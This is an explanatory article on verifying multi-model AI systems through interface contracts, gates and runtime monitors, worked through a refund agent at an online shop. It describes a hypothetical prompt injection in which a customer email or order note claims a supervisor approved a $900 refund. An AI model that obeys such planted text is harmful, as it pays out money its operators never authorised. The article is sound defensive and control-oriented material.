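# Verifying multi-component AI systems: interface guarantees and runtime monitoring

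## Systems built from several models and tools, and two ways to check them

A multi-component AI system combines one or more AI models with ordinary software such as databases, search engines and payment services. Researchers often call this a compound AI system, which the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines as a system that handles AI tasks with "multiple interacting components". The central part is usually a large language model (LLM), a model trained to produce text. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) lists the other parts as tools, agents, retrievers that fetch documents, and orchestrators that divide up the work. An agent is a model that runs in a loop and chooses each step based on the last result. Verifying such a system means finding reasons to believe that the whole system will behave acceptably, even though nobody can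 prove that the models inside it will.

Combining several models in one product seems to be common, though the data are thin. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had agents in pilot or full use between July and October 2025. Only 22 of them answered the question about the number of models, and 59% of those used more than one. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, half of which combined models. Some sent easy subtasks to a cheaper model, some needed a speech model alongside a text model, and one kept an old model running because newer ones broke its workflow. The stakes can be high, since 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data.

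### How the parts work together

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on anything, it writes a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and the values to run it with. Software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result, as text, to what the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a final answer. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing them. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

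Companies already run customer service this way. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents in use at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users. Such agents typically have 5 to 15 tools, some of which take actions like reissuing a card or changing a payment plan. Nubank logs every tool call with its inputs, outputs and errors, and the agent passes the conversation to a person when it cannot finish. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) starts from a similar helpdesk with several agents, which reads incoming email, fetches the customer's history, queries a delivery service and drafts a reply.

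Consider a smaller system of the same kind at an online shop. An orchestrator model reads customers' messages and decides what to do about them. A database agent, which is a second model, looks up orders. A refund tool, which is ordinary code, pays money back. A messaging agent, a third model, writes and sends email. The shop has three rules for refunds: a member of staff must approve each one beforehand, none may exceed $100, and a confirmation to the customer must follow. Suppose a customer writes that an $80 lamp arrived broken. A run in which everything goes well looks like this:

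1. The orchestrator reads the email and asks the database agent for the order.
2. The database agent queries the order table and returns a summary: one lamp, $80, delivered on Tuesday.
3. The orchestrator asks for approval, and a member of staff grants it.
4. The orchestrator calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount.
5. The refund tool pays $80 and returns a success message.
6. The orchestrator passes this on to the messaging agent, which emails a confirmation.

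This example illustrates most of the vocabulary for verifying such systems. A *component* is a model, agent, tool or data source that is one part of the larger system, so the three models, the refund tool and the order table are all components. An *interface* is the boundary at which a component exchanges messages, data or tool calls with the rest of the system. For the refund tool, that is the call in step 4 and the reply in step 5. The *trace* is the ordered record of one run's messages, tool calls and results, roughly the list above, and it omits whatever the models computed between steps. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo argue in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) that this omission matters little for irreversible harms, because a model's reasoning affects the outside world only through the calls it issues.

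A *trust assumption* is a stated limit on what the rest of the system relies on a component to do or not do. "The refund tool pays exactly the amount in the call" is a strong assumption, but a reasonable one for forty lines of tested code. The shop might assume almost nothing about the orchestrator, which may propose any amount for any order at any time.

One reason for such caution is *prompt injection*, which is text in a model's input data that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The lamp customer could end the email with a line saying that a supervisor has approved $900 and the assistant should pay at once. If the same line were in an old order note, the database agent might copy it into its summary, and the orchestrator would receive it as part of another component's answer, with no sign that a stranger wrote it. Honest mistakes spread the same way. Paduraru and colleagues list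 these as separate kinds of failure, one in which hostile text changes what an agent does and another in which later agents treat an upstream factual error as authoritative.

### Limiting what may cross an interface, and watching what happens

Xiao and colleagues name three problems with language models: they make things up, their behaviour is unstable, and attackers can manipulate them. Testing finds some of these problems in advance, but attackers choose their inputs after the tests are over, and no known method can predict from a model's internals what it will do on every input. One response is an *interface guarantee*, a restriction on what may cross an interface, enforced whatever the component does internally. The usual means is a *gate*, a check that can stop an action before it takes effect. In the shop, the gate is a little code in front of the refund tool that compares the amount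 with $100, looks for a recorded approval for that order, and refuses the call if either test fails. The gate applies the same tests whether the orchestrator is right, wrong or under an attacker's influence.

Paduraru and colleagues propose giving each agent a list of services and parameter ranges it may use, and having a mediator allow, rewrite or block every external action the agent proposes. They report no experiments yet. The teams with deployed systems in the study by Pan and colleagues use cruder controls, such as read-only access, wrappers that hide the production system, and compulsory human approval at critical steps.

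Rules cover only the failures that someone has thought of. The messaging agent might tell the customer that the broken lamp is safe to plug in, or quote another customer's address. One person might collect approved refunds of $95 through thirty accounts. None of this would break the shop's three rules. The shop could add a rule against each failure once someone thought of it, but other unforeseen failures could still occur. *Runtime monitoring* addresses this problem by continuously observing and judging the system's behaviour while it operates. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) broadly defines a *monitor* as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. The device can be a script or another model that has read many conversations and flags unusual ones.

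In practice, teams rely heavily on human and model judgement. Among 31 respondents in Pan and colleagues' survey, 74% evaluated their agents with people in the loop, 52% with a model as judge and 42% with rules. The interviews suggest this is because customer support and compliance work require expertise that checks on form cannot capture. The survey figures cover evaluation during both development and operation, so they are only weak evidence about live monitoring.

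### Three differences between the approaches

Interface guarantees and monitoring both require work before deployment, and both operate while the system runs. Engineers write the $100 rule before launch, and the gate then applies it to every refund. Before monitoring starts, somebody has to choose what to record and where to set the alarm. The two approaches differ on three points.

The most obvious consideration is whether the check can run before the effect. A gate works well for refunds because the request includes the amount. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting what agents spend, points out that a system learns how many tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) a model call has used only after the call ends. A budget check can therefore stop the next call but not the one that overspends. The shop's confirmation rule is also hard to check in advance, because the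 email doesn't exist yet when the refund goes out and the violation would be a failure to send it.

A gate offers little protection unless every action must pass through it, a condition called *complete mediation*. If the database agent's account can also write to the payments table, an attacker can get money without using the refund tool and so bypass its $100 limit. A monitor can still be useful without complete coverage. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a model score its confidence in each response, and people then review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest.

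The last difference is whether the verdict follows a fixed rule or a statistical judgement. Xiao and colleagues translate each rule into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. They contrast this with LLM judges, whose verdicts vary and are hard to reproduce. Gupta and colleagues add that such judges have systematic biases, for instance towards longer answers. A reproducible verdict can still be wrong; for example, the $100 rule will always pass a fraudulent claim for $99.

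These properties can occur in almost any combination, as some possible checks in the shop show.

| Check | Precedes the effect | Covers every action of its kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that refuses refunds above $100 | Yes | Yes | Fixed rule |
| Model that screens each email before it goes out | Yes | Yes | Statistical |
| Nightly search of the log for refunds without a confirmation | No | Yes | Fixed rule |
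| Model that grades a sample of finished conversations | No | No | Statistical |

The first row is the typical interface guarantee and the last is the typical monitor. The middle rows are mixtures, which are common in real products. The same rule can also serve as either one. ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' system, uses the same rules to block calls in a live run and to score recorded traces later. *ToolContractGate* (2026) applies ten fixed checks to each tool request, and has a shadow mode that records the verdict but lets the request through. An operator could run a new rule in shadow mode for a month, count the legitimate refunds it would have blocked, and only then let it block requests.

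The first row supports a stronger kind of claim than the others. If the gate code is correct and there is no other way to pay out money, the shop can guarantee that no refund above $100 will go out, even if the orchestrator is fully compromised. For the email screen, the shop can state an error rate measured on past emails, which may get worse when attackers adapt. The guarantee is very narrow, however, and doesn't cover whether the customer deserved the refund.

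### Where the two approaches come from

Both ideas are much older than language models. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, building on work by Robert Floyd, introduced the notation P{Q}R: if the statement P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes, provided that it does finish. A rule of composition joins such statements together:

If P{Q₁}R₁ and R₁{Q₂}R, then P{Q₁; Q₂}R.

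Let Q₁ be a procedure that obtains approval for a refund and Q₂ one that pays it. Suppose a proof shows that Q₁ always ends with a valid approval on record, and that Q₂, started with a valid approval on record, always ends in a permitted refund. Then running Q₁ followed by Q₂ always ends in a permitted refund, and nobody needs to look inside either program again. This conclusion depends on proofs about both parts. Hoare's starting point was that one can, in principle, deduce everything a program does from its text. A language model's weights are also such a text, in a sense, but nobody knows how to deduce what the model does from them.

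Hoare left out programs that run in parallel, where one can change data while another is using it. Jones addressed this case in 1983 in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*. Earlier methods proved each finished part correct and then checked whether the proofs interfered with each other, so a wrong assumption might not be found until all the work was done. Jones included interference in the specification from the start. A rely-condition states what interference a program may assume from the others, and a guarantee-condition limits the interference it may cause. For example, the shop's refund tool relies on nobody altering an approval between the check and the payment, so every other component with access to approvals must guarantee that it won't. Assume-guarantee contracts pair assumptions with guarantees in the same way and come with an algebra for combining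 the contracts.

In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) turned Hoare's idea into everyday advice for programmers. Each routine gets a precondition, which the caller must meet, and a postcondition, which the routine must deliver. Meyer compares this to hiring a courier in Paris. The client hands over a parcel of at most five kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the parcel is too heavy, the courier doesn't have to deliver it. The contract also settles who is at fault, since the bug is in the caller if the precondition is broken and in the routine if the postcondition is.

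Meyer's advice to make one side responsible for each condition, and never to test it on both, transfers badly to AI systems. The advice was meant to keep software simple, and it suits what the same article calls "honest parties". An orchestrator that has just read a hostile email is not an honest party, so the refund tool has to check the amount even if the orchestrator's instructions already forbid large refunds.

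Runtime verification, the main ancestor of monitoring, grew out of model checking, a technique that examines every possible execution of a mathematical model of a system. Runtime verification checks only the execution at hand. The field's first workshop met in Paris on 23 July 2001, according to the entry *1st RV@CAV 2001* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. Leucker and Schallhart stress that the method works on black boxes, such as library code that arrives without its source. A company that rents a language model is in roughly the same position. In its basic form, runtime verification only detects violations, but code can be added to react to them. In Leucker and Schallhart's example, a web server answers requests freely while a monitor watches for users who ask for a document without having logged in, and extra code then shows those users a login screen.

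Leucker and Schallhart already saw that monitors could enforce contracts, and ContrAgent combines monitoring and contracts in this way. Leucker and Schallhart's definition of a monitor allows a verdict to be a probability, but in their field software normally generates monitors from a formal specification. An LLM that grades conversations against a page of written guidance has no formal specification, so engineers have to measure its error rate on examples because they cannot derive it.

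## Stating what a component assumes and guarantees

Meyer's courier contract covers a single call between two parties. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) gives a more general theory, written mainly for companies that assemble cars, aircraft and electronics from parts built by different suppliers. Putting these parts together often causes problems. In 2008 market data cited in the paper, 63% of integration and testing tasks in the car industry ran late. A recurring cause of failure is a condition that one side assumed but never wrote down, for example about what else uses a shared resource.

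An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component assumes about its environment and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. The environment is everything the component interacts with, so each component in the shop is part of the others' environments.

### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A behaviour, in this theory, is one complete history of what happens at the interfaces during a run. A component M is the set of all behaviours it allows. A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where A contains the behaviours that meet the assumption and G contains those that meet the guarantee. M satisfies C if every behaviour of M lies in G or outside A:

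M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

Here ¬A stands for all behaviours outside A. Xiao and colleagues apply the definition to a refund agent. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and guarantees that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service supplies a false limit and the agent follows it, the agent has kept its contract and the service is at fault. A customer's refund request belongs in the guarantee, because it is an event that creates a duty during the run and the environment isn't required to supply it.

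A contract is *consistent* if at least one component can satisfy it, and *compatible* if at least one environment can meet its assumption, which only requires A to be non-empty. An incompatible contract is worthless because every behaviour lies outside an empty A, so every component satisfies the contract, including one that drains the shop's bank account.

Two different contracts can accept exactly the same components and environments, because behaviours outside A never count against a component. Replacing G with G ∪ ¬A removes this ambiguity and puts the contract in *saturated* form. Satisfaction then simplifies to M ⊆ G. In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) used the Coq proof assistant to prove that saturation doesn't change a contract's meaning. They knew of no earlier contract framework with a formal proof of correctness.

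### Replacing one component with another

Suppose the shop wants to replace the model behind its database agent. The new agent is a safe substitute if its contract C′ = (A′, G′) *refines* the old one. For saturated contracts, this means

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G

so the new agent works in at least as many environments and promises at least as much. If the old agent assumed that every query names a real order, and the new one also copes with invented order numbers by replying "not found", the new contract refines the old.

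If two components have compatible contracts and each moves to a refined contract, the new contracts are still compatible, and their joint contract refines the old one. Suppliers can therefore work separately, and the shop can change its database agent without re-examining the refund tool. The team in Pan and colleagues' study that was stuck with an old model would have benefited from a contract only if it covered what the team's workflow depended on, which may well have been something like the layout of a summary.

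One component can also have several contracts, say one on the amounts it pays and another on its speed. Their *conjunction* is (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂). The component must work wherever either assumption holds and deliver the guarantee paired with it.

### Composing two contracts

Composition concerns two different components working side by side. For saturated contracts, the joint guarantee is G = G₁ ∩ G₂, since both components keep their promises. The joint assumption is

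A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

*Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015), a set of slides by the same group, derives this from the aim that the pair should demand as little as possible from the outside world. The pair's assumption is the largest set A for which A and each component's guarantee together ensure the other component's assumption, so A ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ and A ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂. This set is (A₁ ∪ ¬G₂) ∩ (A₂ ∪ ¬G₁), which saturation reduces to the formula above.

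An example from the shop makes this easier to see. Suppose the shop adds a rule that no single refund may exceed the price the customer paid. The refund tool asks the database agent for that price and refuses to pay more. Three facts about a run matter, and each letter also stands for the set of runs in which the fact is true:

- q: the query names a real order
- r: the database agent reports the right price
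- p: the payment is no larger than the price paid

The database agent's contract is (q, r), where q is the assumption that the order is real and r is the guarantee that the agent reports the right price. The refund tool's contract is (r, p), which assumes r and guarantees p, that the tool doesn't overpay. Composing the two contracts takes four steps.

1. Saturate both contracts. The guarantees become r ∪ ¬q and p ∪ ¬r.
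2. Intersect the guarantees, which gives G = (r ∪ ¬q) ∩ (p ∪ ¬r).
3. Work out the joint assumption, (q ∩ r) ∪ ¬G. A run falls outside G if the order was real but the price was wrong, or if the price was right but the payment was too large. So A = (q ∩ r) ∪ (q ∩ ¬r) ∪ (r ∩ ¬p), which simplifies to q ∪ (r ∩ ¬p).
4. Set aside r ∩ ¬p, because a refund tool that satisfies its contract never produces such a run. This leaves q.

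The database agent's guarantee satisfies the refund tool's assumption about the price. If the order is real, the price is right, so the payment is within the limit. An overpayment can now happen only when the query doesn't name a real order. The orchestrator writes that query and may write anything, so the shop still needs a few lines of code to look up the order number first.

Now suppose the shop must never refund more in total than the customer paid, and the lamp customer asks for a refund twice. The database agent correctly reports $80 both times. The refund tool keeps no record of past refunds, so it can guarantee the limit only under an extra assumption, u, that no earlier refund has gone out for this order. The database agent doesn't guarantee u, so the same four steps now leave q ∩ u as the joint assumption.

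The algebra doesn't flag this as an error. The unmet assumption becomes an assumption about the pair's environment, and the two contracts still count as compatible because an environment in which nobody asks for a refund twice would meet it. Engineers find the gap only if they identify which component guarantees each remaining assumption. In this case, no component guarantees it, and neither does the customer. One fix is to have the database agent report the price minus any earlier refunds.

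All of this assumes that each component satisfies its contract. A proof may be feasible for the refund tool, but not for the database agent, which is a language model. Benveniste and colleagues note in the slides that tests can show that a component violates its contract, but not that it satisfies it. A gate can enforce the contract instead. If the gate's code reads the price from the order table and overwrites the model's figure, the model and the gate together satisfy the contract, even though the model alone may not. Where no such gate is possible, the best available contract may hold only with some probability, and the set algebra no longer applies without modification.

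Composing contracts for language-model agents is also still mostly a plan. Xiao and colleagues check each contract for consistency and compatibility and search their library for conflicting rules, but they describe the work as a first step towards composing and refining agent contracts.

### When each part relies on the other

In the lookup example, the refund tool relies on the database agent but not the other way round. Mutual reliance is harder, and according to the slides, circular reasoning was the main issue when researchers began to write contracts for behaviour over time in the early 1990s. Suppose the refund tool guarantees that it will eventually pay if a confirmation eventually goes out, and the messaging agent guarantees that it will eventually send the confirmation if the payment eventually happens. Together, these contracts don't ensure that either the payment or the confirmation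 will happen. If neither component ever does anything, both assumptions are false, so both contracts hold even though the customer gets no money.

When each component's guarantee implies the other's assumption, the full composition rule correctly gives the joint assumption A₁ ∪ A₂. At least one of the two assumptions must therefore hold for some independent reason. It is a mistake to use each guarantee to discharge the other component's assumption and then treat the pair as needing nothing from outside.

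Some circular arguments are sound. Suppose two components can write to the table of approvals. Each guarantees that it will not add a false approval, as long as the table has contained no false approval up to that moment. If the table starts clean, it stays clean. If a false approval did appear, one of the two components must have written the first one while the table was still clean, which would break that component's guarantee.

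This argument works only if nothing is wrong at the start, each guarantee reaches one step further in time than the assumption behind it, and any failure has a first moment. Violations of a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens, have such a moment because they show up within a finite part of a run. Violations of a *liveness property*, a requirement that something good eventually happens, do not. For example, "the refund will arrive eventually" could still come true after any finite wait.

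*Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) builds similar restrictions into a method for dividing a shared task among agents. An agent's output at each step depends only on what it received earlier. The shared requirement must be a safety property, although an agent's private goals may include liveness. In the paper's example, two transport vehicles and a camera vehicle serve a building site. After each call, the camera vehicle and at least one transport vehicle must arrive within two time steps. Each transport vehicle might leave the trip to the other, so the contract must also settle how they share the work. Dewes and Dimitrova prove the method sound for agents that are finite-state machines with known transitions, which are very different from language models.

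The deadline in that example is worth copying. "A confirmation must follow within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a missing email is a definite violation once the ten minutes are up. Without the deadline, it would be a liveness property. The shop loses little by including the deadline, and its components can then rely on each other more safely.

### What a contract can express

Contract algebra works on any sets of behaviours, but using a contract on a running system requires describing those sets in terms that software can test. Xiao and colleagues build contracts from a fixed vocabulary of tests and compile them into checks on tool calls. The tests cover, among other things, which tool the agent called, whether an argument matches a pattern or lies in an allowed set, how often the agent has called a tool, how many tokens it has used, what permissions the caller holds, and whether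 one agent has read data that another wrote. Operators such as "always", "next" and "until" combine these tests into rules about order. Most of what the shop would want to enforce at an interface can be written this way.

| Requirement | Example in the shop | What the check has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The amount is a number, in dollars | The call |
| Amount | No refund exceeds $100 | The call |
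| Order | Approval comes before payment | The trace so far |
| Permission | Only the refund tool may write to the payments table | Who is calling |
| Origin of data | The order number comes from the shop's records, not from a customer's email | Where each value came from |

"The assistant should be helpful" and "the assistant should be truthful" cannot be checked from the message trace alone. Whether a broken lamp is safe to plug in depends on the lamp, and no message in the trace can establish that. Helpfulness depends on what the customer wanted, which the customer may have expressed badly. The shop can enforce parts of these requirements. For example, it can require that the amount in the confirmation email equal the amount paid, which rules out one kind of falsehood. It could also block emails containing "perfectly safe", but the model could then make the same claim by writing that there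 is no danger.

Properties that are hard to check, such as helpfulness, are usually covered by written principles instead of interface rules. Constitutional AI, for example, is a training method that steers a model with a list of principles in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), counts 58 of these principles and points out that two of them may conflict, and that there is no way to prove or disprove that a model complies with any one of them. The line between checkable rules and hard-to-check properties isn't perfectly sharp. A gate can enforce the rule "A member of staff must approve each refund" by checking that an approval exists in the database, but whether the employee read the request is about as hard to check as helpfulness.

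### Translating requirements into formal language

Even when a requirement can be stated formally, few shop managers can write temporal logic. They could have a language model translate the requirement, but the translation may be wrong. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of LLM agents, and conclude that specification is the bottleneck. Their main evidence is that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations into a planning language were semantically correct, meaning that they described the same task as the original text.

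Both ends of that range come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The lower figure is for GPT-4o, given no examples, and the higher one is for the best model the researchers fine-tuned for the task. A problem written in PDDL, the target language, lists the objects, the facts true at the start and the facts that should be true at the end, so that a planning program can search for the steps in between. The tasks come from three simple settings, such as stacking blocks. *Planetarium* grades an answer by turning it into a graph of objects and facts, adding any facts that every goal state must contain, and testing whether the graph matches that of the reference answer. The method is fairly lenient. For example, if the text asks for a tower of height three without naming the blocks, it accepts any blocks.

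The result is alarming because the wrong answers looked right. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve. Anyone who checked only whether the planner found a plan would have accepted almost all of them, though three quarters were wrong.

Newer results vary too much for a single percentage to describe the state of the art. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested the small model GPT-4.1 mini and allowed it up to two repairs after automatic feedback. On Planetarium tasks it got 26.7% right, or 41.7% after seeing one worked example. In similar settings on a second benchmark, AutoPlanBench, it got 84.2% right without an example and 71.4% with one. One likely reason for the gap is that AutoPlanBench's descriptions were generated from the formal answers using templates,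 so the text was already close to PDDL. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate goals that video game testers had written informally. All six exceeded 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%. But this task covered only goals in one narrow domain, not the whole starting situation.

The range in the review is therefore out of date as an estimate of what models can do, and it covered only two models on one benchmark. The gap between how many problems look right and how many are right has held up better. Rosa and colleagues' pipeline accepted a problem only if it parsed, used the domain's vocabulary correctly, had a valid plan and satisfied a critic, which was the same model with different instructions. On Planetarium tasks with a worked example, a fifth of all problems passed every check but did not match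 the reference. On harder problems involving time and quantities, the pipeline accepted 73.3% with an example, but only 6.7% matched. That comparison is too harsh, since a problem can differ from the reference and still be faithful to the text. Runs with the stronger GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern.

None of these experiments translated safety rules for a system like the shop's. Such rules are usually shorter than a planning problem but also vaguer. For temporal logic, the usual language for these rules, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time but get the meaning wrong much more often than the form. They found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. They rate seven of their review's nine main claims at the lowest level of certainty, and a repeat search found ten eligible studies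 that the first search had missed.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can succeed even if the requirement was translated into a formal statement incorrectly. The checker may correctly confirm that the system satisfies the formal statement, but people then read the result as if it were about the original requirement. Suppose the shop's rule "a confirmation must follow each refund" is translated as "each confirmation must have a refund before it". A messaging agent that never sends anything satisfies the translated rule but violates the original whenever there is a refund.

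Assumptions can cause the same problem less visibly. Suppose a contract assumes that the "approver" field holds a staff number, and a software update renames the field. The assumption is now false in every run, so no run can violate the contract, and a checker that looks only for violations will report none. Xiao and colleagues' system reports failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees, so it would expose this error.

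Specialists make such slips too. The printed formula for conjunction in Kastenbaum and colleagues' paper swaps the union and the intersection. The definition in their Coq code and the theorems about it are correct, but Coq cannot compare the code with the text that explains it.

Back-translation addresses part of the problem. Software or a model turns the formal rule back into ordinary language, and the person who wrote the requirement compares the result with the original. This should catch the reversed confirmation rule, a wrong number or a missing condition. Rosa and colleagues leave it to future work to explain the formal version to the user. Other systems in Dantas and colleagues' review prompt the user to clarify unclear wording before translating it, or split a complicated requirement into simpler parts. Errors became rarer, but some remained, especially where a requirement was new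 or ambiguous.

Back-translation is also weakest when a requirement is ambiguous. "No refund may exceed $100" could limit each payment or the total for an order. If the formal rule limits each payment, the back-translation will probably read "no refund may exceed $100", and a manager who meant the total will approve it. Concrete cases work better. Benveniste and colleagues describe tools that "play out" a set of contracts by generating the behaviours they permit. If the manager sees two $60 refunds for the same order marked as permitted, they will notice the problem without reading any logic.

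Leaving the comparison to a model looks risky on current evidence. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand, 13 were right. The critic had accepted 3 unfaithful translations, and 8 of the 12 it rejected were faithful. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to remove the human reviewer. However, a person who compares a rule with its translation is unlikely to notice that another rule is missing. Having to write down assumptions helps somewhat with this. Benveniste and colleagues report that industrial partners in the European research project Speeds found that contracts substantially improved the quality of their requirements.

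## What a check on one run can establish

Watching a system run is not enough to enforce some requirements, even if the formal version matches exactly what the manager meant. A gate has access only to the trace of one run up to the present, not to what will happen later in that run or what would have happened in a different one.

### Monitors that can only stop a run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what this means for mechanisms that observe each step a program is about to take and halt the program if the step would break a policy. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work like this. Schneider calls them execution monitors, though they are also gates, since they act before the step takes effect. A policy, in this theory, is a test on the set of all runs a system could produce. A halting monitor can enforce it only if three conditions hold:

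1. The policy judges each run separately, because the monitor observes only one.
2. Once part of a run breaks the policy, no continuation can repair it. The monitor cannot wait for a repair, because the program might stop before the repair comes.
3. Any run that breaks the policy does so after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to halt it at some point.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, so halting monitors can enforce only safety properties. The shop's rule that approval comes before payment is one example. Its monitor is an automaton with two states, "no approval yet" and "approved". The first state has no transition for paying a refund, so the monitor halts any run that tries to pay one before approval.

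The rule that a confirmation email must eventually follow each refund is a liveness property. It fails the second condition because the email could still come at any point after the payment. Halting the run would prevent the email from being sent, and refusing refunds that have no confirmation yet would block every refund. In a similar example from Schneider about online commerce, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

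A ten-minute deadline makes the confirmation rule a safety property, but a halting monitor still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program halts. Schneider uses this kind of deadline to show that some safety properties are unenforceable. If the deadline counts steps instead of minutes, the monitor can halt the run before the last permitted step passes without an email. The rule then technically holds, but the customer still doesn't get an email.

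### Monitors that can hold back or add actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) examines what monitors gain from finer responses than halting the program. A suppression automaton can halt the program or drop single actions, an insertion automaton can halt it or add actions, and an edit automaton can do all three. A good monitor must be *sound*, meaning that the actions it outputs always obey the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey.

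The answer depends on how strictly one interprets transparency. If the monitor must pass on each action of a valid run before it receives the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, the extra powers add nothing, and all these monitors enforce exactly the safety properties. For example, when the refund's payment request arrives, the monitor would have to both change something in case the run ends without an email and leave everything alone in case the email follows.

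If the monitor may delay actions, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs. It holds back all actions until the sequence so far obeys the policy, then releases them together. In an example by Ligatti and colleagues, a market's monitor lets a customer take apples only if the customer also pays for them.

This result is less useful for agents than it sounds. If the shop's monitor held back the refund until the orchestrator asked for a confirmation email, the run would get stuck, because the orchestrator asks for the email only after the refund tool has reported success. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that the strict reading is usually the right one for interactive programs, which need a result from one action before they choose the next, as agents do with most tool calls.

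An edit automaton could instead pay the refund, send a standard confirmation itself, and drop the messaging agent's version if one arrives. That works if the shop regards the two emails as equivalent and the mail server is up. Engineers could also restrict which runs are possible. Ligatti and colleagues describe programs that engineers have edited to close all open files at every exit. A halting monitor can let such a program open a file, since every possible run closes it. Similarly, if ordinary code sends any missing confirmations when a session ends, the monitor can safely allow the refund.

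### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor also needs something to report while the confirmation is outstanding. "Violated" would be premature, and "satisfied" would be wrong. Runtime verification therefore uses four verdicts, which De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, define for processes that eventually end:

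- *Permanently true*: the rule holds, however the run continues.
- *Permanently false*: the rule is broken, and nothing later can repair it.
- *True so far*: the rule would hold if the run ended now, but a later event could break it.
- *False so far*: the rule would fail if the run ended now, but a later event could repair it.

The lamp refund produces three of them.

| Point in the run | No refund exceeds $100 | A confirmation follows each refund | The database agent looks up the order at least once |
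|---|---|---|---|
| Start | True so far | True so far | False so far |
| After the lookup | True so far | True so far | Permanently true |
| After the payment | True so far | False so far | Permanently true |
| After the email | True so far | True so far | Permanently true |

A $900 refund would make the limit permanently false. To prevent this, a gate computes the verdict as if the proposed call had happened, and blocks the call if the result is permanently false. ContrAgent, from Xiao and colleagues, blocks calls on this basis. It doesn't block a call that leaves a rule only false so far, since otherwise no refund could start. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) uses the same four verdicts for rules that compare numbers.

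Once a session ends, no later event can satisfy a rule that was false so far. A check at this point can therefore refute the confirmation rule, which no earlier check could do. ContrAgent first reminds the agent of every outstanding duty, and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act. The money has already gone out by then, so the check detects the failure but doesn't prevent it. The shop also has to decide when a session ends, which isn't obvious if the customer replies the next morning.

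Rules can refer to verdicts on other rules. De Giacomo and colleagues formalise duties that begin when another rule becomes permanently false. For example, the shop could require staff to phone the customer if the ten-minute deadline passes without an email.

### Requirements that compare runs

Suppose the shop requires that text in old order notes not influence refunds. One note contains the line "pay this customer at once", and the orchestrator then pays an approved $80 refund. It might have paid the same $80 without the note, but the trace can't show whether it would have, because it only covers the run with the note.

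Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general account of such requirements. An ordinary property P is a set of traces, and a system with the set of runs T satisfies it if T ⊆ P, which one can check run by run. A *hyperproperty* H is a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of acceptable systems, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. The standard example is *noninterference*, which says that secret inputs must not affect what the public observes. With order notes in place of secrets and refunds in place of public outputs, it reads:

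For every run t in T there is a run t′ in T with no order notes and the same refunds as t.

This version is for deterministic systems, but language models usually pick their words partly at random. For systems with several possible outcomes, Clarkson and Schneider give a version in which, for any two runs, there must be a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. This is too weak for a language model. If a note raises the chance of an improper refund from one in a thousand to nine in ten, both outcomes are possible with and without the note, so the requirement can still hold. A useful version would have to compare probabilities.

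A replacement component that refines the old contract keeps every ordinary property the contract ensured, but it can break a hyperproperty. Suppose the contract lets the database agent list a customer's orders in any sequence, and the orchestrator tends to refund the first order listed. The old agent shuffled the list, but the new one puts the order with the most urgent note first. The contract permits every list the new agent produces, yet the notes now influence which order is refunded.

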